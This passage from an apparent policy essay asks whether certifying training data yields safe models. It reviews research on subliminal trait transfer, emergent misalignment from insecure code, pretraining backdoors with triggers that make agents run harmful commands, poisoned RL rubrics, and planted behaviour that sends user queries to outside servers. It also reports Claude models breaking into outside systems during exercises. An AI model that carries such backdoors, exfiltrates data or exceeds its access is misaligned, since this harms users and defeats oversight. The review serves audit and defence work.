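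*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) summarises studies that found a mild to strong lean to the left in most leading models, especially on polarised subjects, although some of the models took right-leaning positions on other subjects. The questionnaires also have faults. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) counts 36 right-leaning and 20 left-leaning statements in the widely used Political Compass Test, so a model that agreed with every statement would look right-wing.

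That study concludes that such audits capture sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they seem to want to hear. It tested six models with 1,643 political questions, varying the introductions but not the questions themselves. An auditor should therefore vary who appears to be asking, and use ordinary accounts so that the developer can't give the auditor special treatment.

Even a reliable finding of bias doesn't reveal its cause. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained 12 reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, after removing the few political items from the training data. They then tested the models on 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. In 11 of the 12 models, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, even though no annotator had been asked about politics.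 Differences in writing style explained little of the gap, and the researchers did not determine its cause. Christian and colleagues' results suggest pre-training as a possible source. The cause matters under the US purchasing order, which bans only intentional bias.

The choice of test can also change which way a model appears to be biased. Fulay and colleagues found a left-leaning bias in ordinary reward models as well, whereas Elle's survey method matched reward models most closely with less-educated Southerners. Both studies included at least one of the same models, UltraRM. The results don't strictly contradict each other, since a group's survey answers cover much more than party politics, but a vendor could quote whichever test suited it.

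To be testable, a rule would have to specify the questions, the scoring method and a limit. For example, an agency could request 1,000 matched pairs of speeches, one for each side of an issue, and have judges pick the more persuasive speech in each pair. If they picked the left-leaning speech 540 times, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 51% to 57%. The model would meet a limit of 60%, but the agency couldn't tell whether it met a limit of 55%. The agency would also have to repeat the test whenever the vendor updated the model.

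## Does compliant data make a compliant model?

Rules about training data usually assume that a model trained on acceptable records will behave acceptably. In 2025, three research groups published results that contradict this. In each case, a developer could have obtained an accurate certificate for the data, and the model would still have learned behaviour that nobody had approved.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

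Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pick up a trait from another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the standard experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to respond as if it loved owls, then ask it to continue short lists of numbers.
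2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. They fine-tune a "student" on the remaining answers, without the instruction about owls. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal. It often names the owl, and it also mentions owls in answers to everyday questions.

A developer that bought this dataset could prove in zero knowledge that every answer consists of numbers, that no record contains personal information, and that the student trained on nothing else. The EU's public summary would name the teacher if it was on the market, but would not reveal the instruction the teacher had received. A preference for owls is harmless, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) reports that misaligned behaviour can pass between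 models in the same way.

According to *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers have shown subliminal learning to occur reliably only when teacher and student share the same initial weights. It also depends on context. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues trained a student using the standard system prompt of Qwen, a Chinese model family. The student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals when that prompt was present, and in 13% without a system prompt. The rate before training was 9%.

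Nief and colleagues attributed the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, because the effect disappeared when they retrained all the weights. Feng and colleagues found that the amount of data matters too. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favored cats, a student with the smallest LoRA adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But full fine-tuning also transferred the trait when the students had far more data. The same dataset can therefore have a strong effect or almost none, depending on a training setting that a certificate for the data doesn't cover.

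Ordinary text can carry a trait between unrelated models. In Draganov, Dur and colleagues' *Phantom Transfer* (2026), a teacher model gave short answers to everyday instructions while favouring a person, country or religion, and filters removed every answer that referred to it. A preference for Ronald Reagan passed from Google's Gemma 3 to other model families. By the study's measure, the transfer succeeded 96% of the time in Qwen3 14B and 74% in Llama 3.1 8B, but never in student models trained on clean data. None of 11 defences applied to the data reliably stopped the transfer, including one that had another model paraphrase every answer.

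Feng and colleagues cite later work in which people and language models could often identify the preference by reading such data. These findings are compatible, because faint traces across thousands of records can show that a dataset leans one way without showing which records to remove. An auditor might therefore be able to refuse to certify a dataset that the developer can't clean.

Preference data can give a model a trait even if nobody adds or alters a record. Hu, Koyejo and Potts selected pairs from a public preference dataset so that models trained on them became sycophantic or misaligned. Every label in such a dataset could still have a valid signature from the vendor that collected it. The trait comes from which pairs the developer left out, so it matters that vendors sign complete batches.

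### From insecure code to malicious answers

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that had an undisclosed security flaw. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The original study called this emergent misalignment.

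How often it happened depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that the original researchers had selected afterwards for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance.

The training data consisted of code, so a certificate that it contained no hate speech, personal information or medical advice would have been correct. Scanning the code for vulnerabilities would probably have caught the problem, but only if a rule required the scan. The 31 risks in China's service standard don't clearly include insecure code.

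Bad advice is harder to detect automatically. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect from wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, so the records an assessor is most likely to miss may be among the most harmful.

The wording of the request also matters. In a comparison dataset from the original study, users asked for insecure code for educational purposes, and the researchers found no emergent misalignment. A scan of the code alone would have flagged both datasets. Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational dataset did become misaligned, but only when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts.

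Other follow-up studies suggest that developers can often avoid the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In five of the seven runs where it appeared, they could have avoided it by stopping training early, after the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is sensitive to superficial features of the data, such as answer length. Wang and colleagues suppressed it by training the model on 200 harmless examples.

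But harmless examples may only hide the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good chat answers. The models passed the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers when asked to format them as Python strings. Models trained on a mixture with 5% insecure code did the same. China's service standard allows up to 5% illegal or unhealthy content in a source, so this limit would not have excluded the mixture even if assessors had counted all the insecure code as such content.

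### A few hundred documents

Limits on the share of bad data face a further problem, because the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor appears to stay nearly constant as models grow. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pre-trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

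The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. Similarly, in fine-tuning, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how well a given number of harmful ones worked.

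For all these models, a certificate that at least 99.9% of the pre-training text was clean would have been correct, and a proof of training would have been genuine. Only a check that recognised the documents themselves could have justified rejecting the models.

A percentage limit also becomes weaker as datasets grow, because the number of bad records needed for a backdoor stays about the same. A limit of 0.1% allows 1,000 bad records in a million and 10,000 in ten million. An absolute limit wouldn't be enough on its own either. In *Phantom Transfer*, 2,000 affected records in a dataset of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in 10,000, so the share mattered more than the number. A regulator would have to limit both, and assessors would still have to recognise the bad records.

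Anthropic describes the study's backdoors as simple ones that trigger "low-stakes behaviors". Further training on clean data weakened some of them, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Two later studies tested this for other planted behaviours and got different results.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes three models that were pre-trained on data including 0.1% planted text, then turned into computer-operating agents with entirely clean post-training. The planted text was meant to make them run a harmful command when a trigger appeared. Given 32 attempts at each test prompt, the smallest model ran the command at least once on 13% of the prompts, the middle one on 52%, and the largest, with 4 billion parameters, on 93%. Without the trigger, the models produced the command in at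 most 0.06% of answers, and their scores on ordinary ability tests looked normal.

A share of 0.1% is about 100 million tokens here, far more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But the largest model retained some of the behaviour even at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the size of Souly and colleagues' set.

By contrast, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that larger models kept less of a planted bias after instruction tuning. The share that survived fell from about 40% at 65 million parameters to under 15% at 709 million and 1.3 billion. The results may differ because clean post-training often affects a general preference but rarely includes a backdoor's trigger. In either case, a developer could have obtained a complete certificate for its post-training data, because all the harmful text came earlier.

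### When the model writes its own training data

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, which a grader scores. The grader may be a reward model, a language model with a rubric, or a program that checks answers. GRPO training favours answers that score better than others to the same prompt (*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, 2026).

Suppose the model writes four answers to the ibuprofen question, and the grader uses the same rubric, with three points for the blood pressure warning and two each for drug interactions and the pharmacist. Now suppose somebody adds a line to the rubric that gives eight points for putting the user at ease.

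| Answer | Original score | Compared with average | New score | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about blood pressure and suggests a pharmacist | 5 | +2 | 5 | 0 |
| Does the same and explains drug interactions | 7 | +4 | 7 | +2 |
| "Yes, that's fine." | 0 | −3 | 0 | −5 |
| "Yes, that's fine, there's no need to worry." | 0 | −3 | 8 | +3 |

Training with the original rubric makes the fourth answer less likely, but training with the extra line makes it more likely than any of the others. The prompt is the same in both cases, so a certificate for the prompts would still be valid. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in reasoning models. When they trained the models with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers about health, law, car maintenance or code, the models became misaligned in unrelated conversations too.

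Training on automatically checked tasks uses no outside preference labels, which removes the risk that those labels are poisoned. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* therefore calls GRPO "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction". But reinforcement learning can amplify a problem the model learned at an earlier stage. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) started with models that had learned, in earlier fine-tuning, to send users' questions to an outside server. The models did this in at most 0.2% of cases before reinforcement learning, but afterwards in 40–98% of cases on the kinds of prompt used in that training and 13–30% on others.

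The researchers had not altered the prompts, the scoring or the training program in the reinforcement learning stage. Sending the question away tended to earn a higher score than answering it unaided, so ordinary training reinforced the planted behaviour, though a weaker version of it did not grow. An audit of this stage alone would have found nothing wrong with what the developer supplied.

A model's answers from one training stage can also become instruction data for the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how a reward signal taught its models to mention goblins in unrelated settings. According to Index.vn's *OpenAI addresses goblins language in Codex and GPT models*, the signal came from a personality option called "Nerdy", which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The Deep Feed (2026) reports that such answers then went into the supervised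 fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. A developer could truthfully label those records "synthetic data from our own model" without revealing anything to an auditor about the reward that shaped them.

A useful commitment for reinforcement learning would therefore cover more than a file of records:

| What the developer commits to | What an auditor could check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Their subjects, their sources and any personal information | Which answers earned high scores |
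| Graders and rubrics | How they score the auditor's own test answers | Whether the model found an unforeseen way to earn points |
| Environments (the files, tools and programs the model can use) | Whether they accept wrong solutions or allow internet access | What outside servers returned, unless the developer recorded it |
| Answers and scores, added batch by batch during training | What the model actually wrote and which answers the grader favoured | Whether the auditor knows what to look for |

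The developer can commit to the first three before training, at least in their initial versions, and publish a new commitment whenever it changes them. Ten passes over 10,000 prompts, with eight answers to each prompt per pass, would produce 800,000 answers. The developer could publish a Merkle root after each batch of answers, so that it couldn't later replace embarrassing ones.

Reading the answers does not guarantee finding the problem. Lai and colleagues had a language model check a sample for suspicious behaviour. With their best instructions, it gave 22 warnings, only one of which was correct. They thought a reviewer looking specifically for unusual uses of tools would probably do better.

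### Should rules cover the data or the outcome?

The case for regulating outcomes is that models harm people through their behavior, and inspecting their data doesn't reliably predict that behavior. Identical insecure-code datasets caused consistent misalignment in two open models but not in ten others. The same lists of numbers transferred a trait strongly with one form of fine-tuning and hardly at all with another. Testing the finished model accounts for these differences. An outcome rule also doesn't need rewriting when developers replace preference pairs with graders, and it lets them train on text that a data rule would forbid when they have a good reason, such as teaching a model what to reject.

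However, outcome rules depend on tests that can miss the behaviour they are meant to detect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures containing up to 90% insecure code. On standard questions, less than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When the system prompt asked for answers in a coding format, the model trained on the 90% mixture gave misaligned answers 25% of the time. An auditor who knew that the data included code would have had a reason to try that format. The wording of a question can also hide a trait. Feng and colleagues found that many student models named "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's preferred animal in everyday answers.

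Even a test that finds misalignment may describe it poorly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed, and that one behaviour could change greatly even when the overall rate was low.

Developers' own tests have also missed serious problems. After Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, but it thought updated training environments probably explained why the biased reasoning involved had become less common in newer models. Auditors therefore have a reason to examine environments as well as answers.

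Data checks can reveal a cause that tests on the model miss. Hu, Koyejo and Potts developed SALVE, which searches for the instruction that makes a set of records most probable. On the number lists, the average loss was 0.516 with the model's usual system prompt, 0.410 with the teacher's real instruction and 0.437 with the instructions SALVE recovered. In 18 of 20 attempts, the recovered instruction named the right animal. SALVE also identified hidden traits in selected preference pairs, and it sometimes found a trait in data that had not changed the student's behaviour. Testing that student would not have revealed the trait, but another developer's training method might have produced it in a model. Before relying on SALVE, an auditor would need to know how often it reports a trait in harmless data.

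Data can also help auditors choose better tests. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how close test prompts were to the training data in the original model's internal representations. After training, the closer prompts tended to produce more malicious answers. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that a closer prompt always produced more malicious answers. The datasets were already known to cause misalignment, so the method doesn't show whether a new dataset is harmful. But an auditor who suspects a dataset could use the method to decide which questions to ask first.

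Draganov and colleagues recommend combining checks on where data came from with audits of the whole dataset and of the finished model. This seems right for hidden traits, since each kind of check can miss something that another might find. Checking the data also gives the auditor a chance to reject a bad dataset before the developer spends money on training.

Some duties don't depend on how a model behaves. If a developer trains a model on patients' notes without their permission, the lack of consent is a problem even if the model never repeats the notes, gives excellent medical advice and passes every outcome test. The same applies if an annotator never agreed to the use of their conversations, or if a publisher's licence excluded training. An auditor can investigate these claims only with the data, the contracts and evidence of what the developer trained on.

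Consent doesn't make a model's medical advice safer, either. Patients could willingly contribute notes that contain dangerous mistakes, and a model could learn those mistakes. A regulator that wants safe advice and respect for patients' wishes therefore needs two rules, one that auditors check on the model and one they check on the data.
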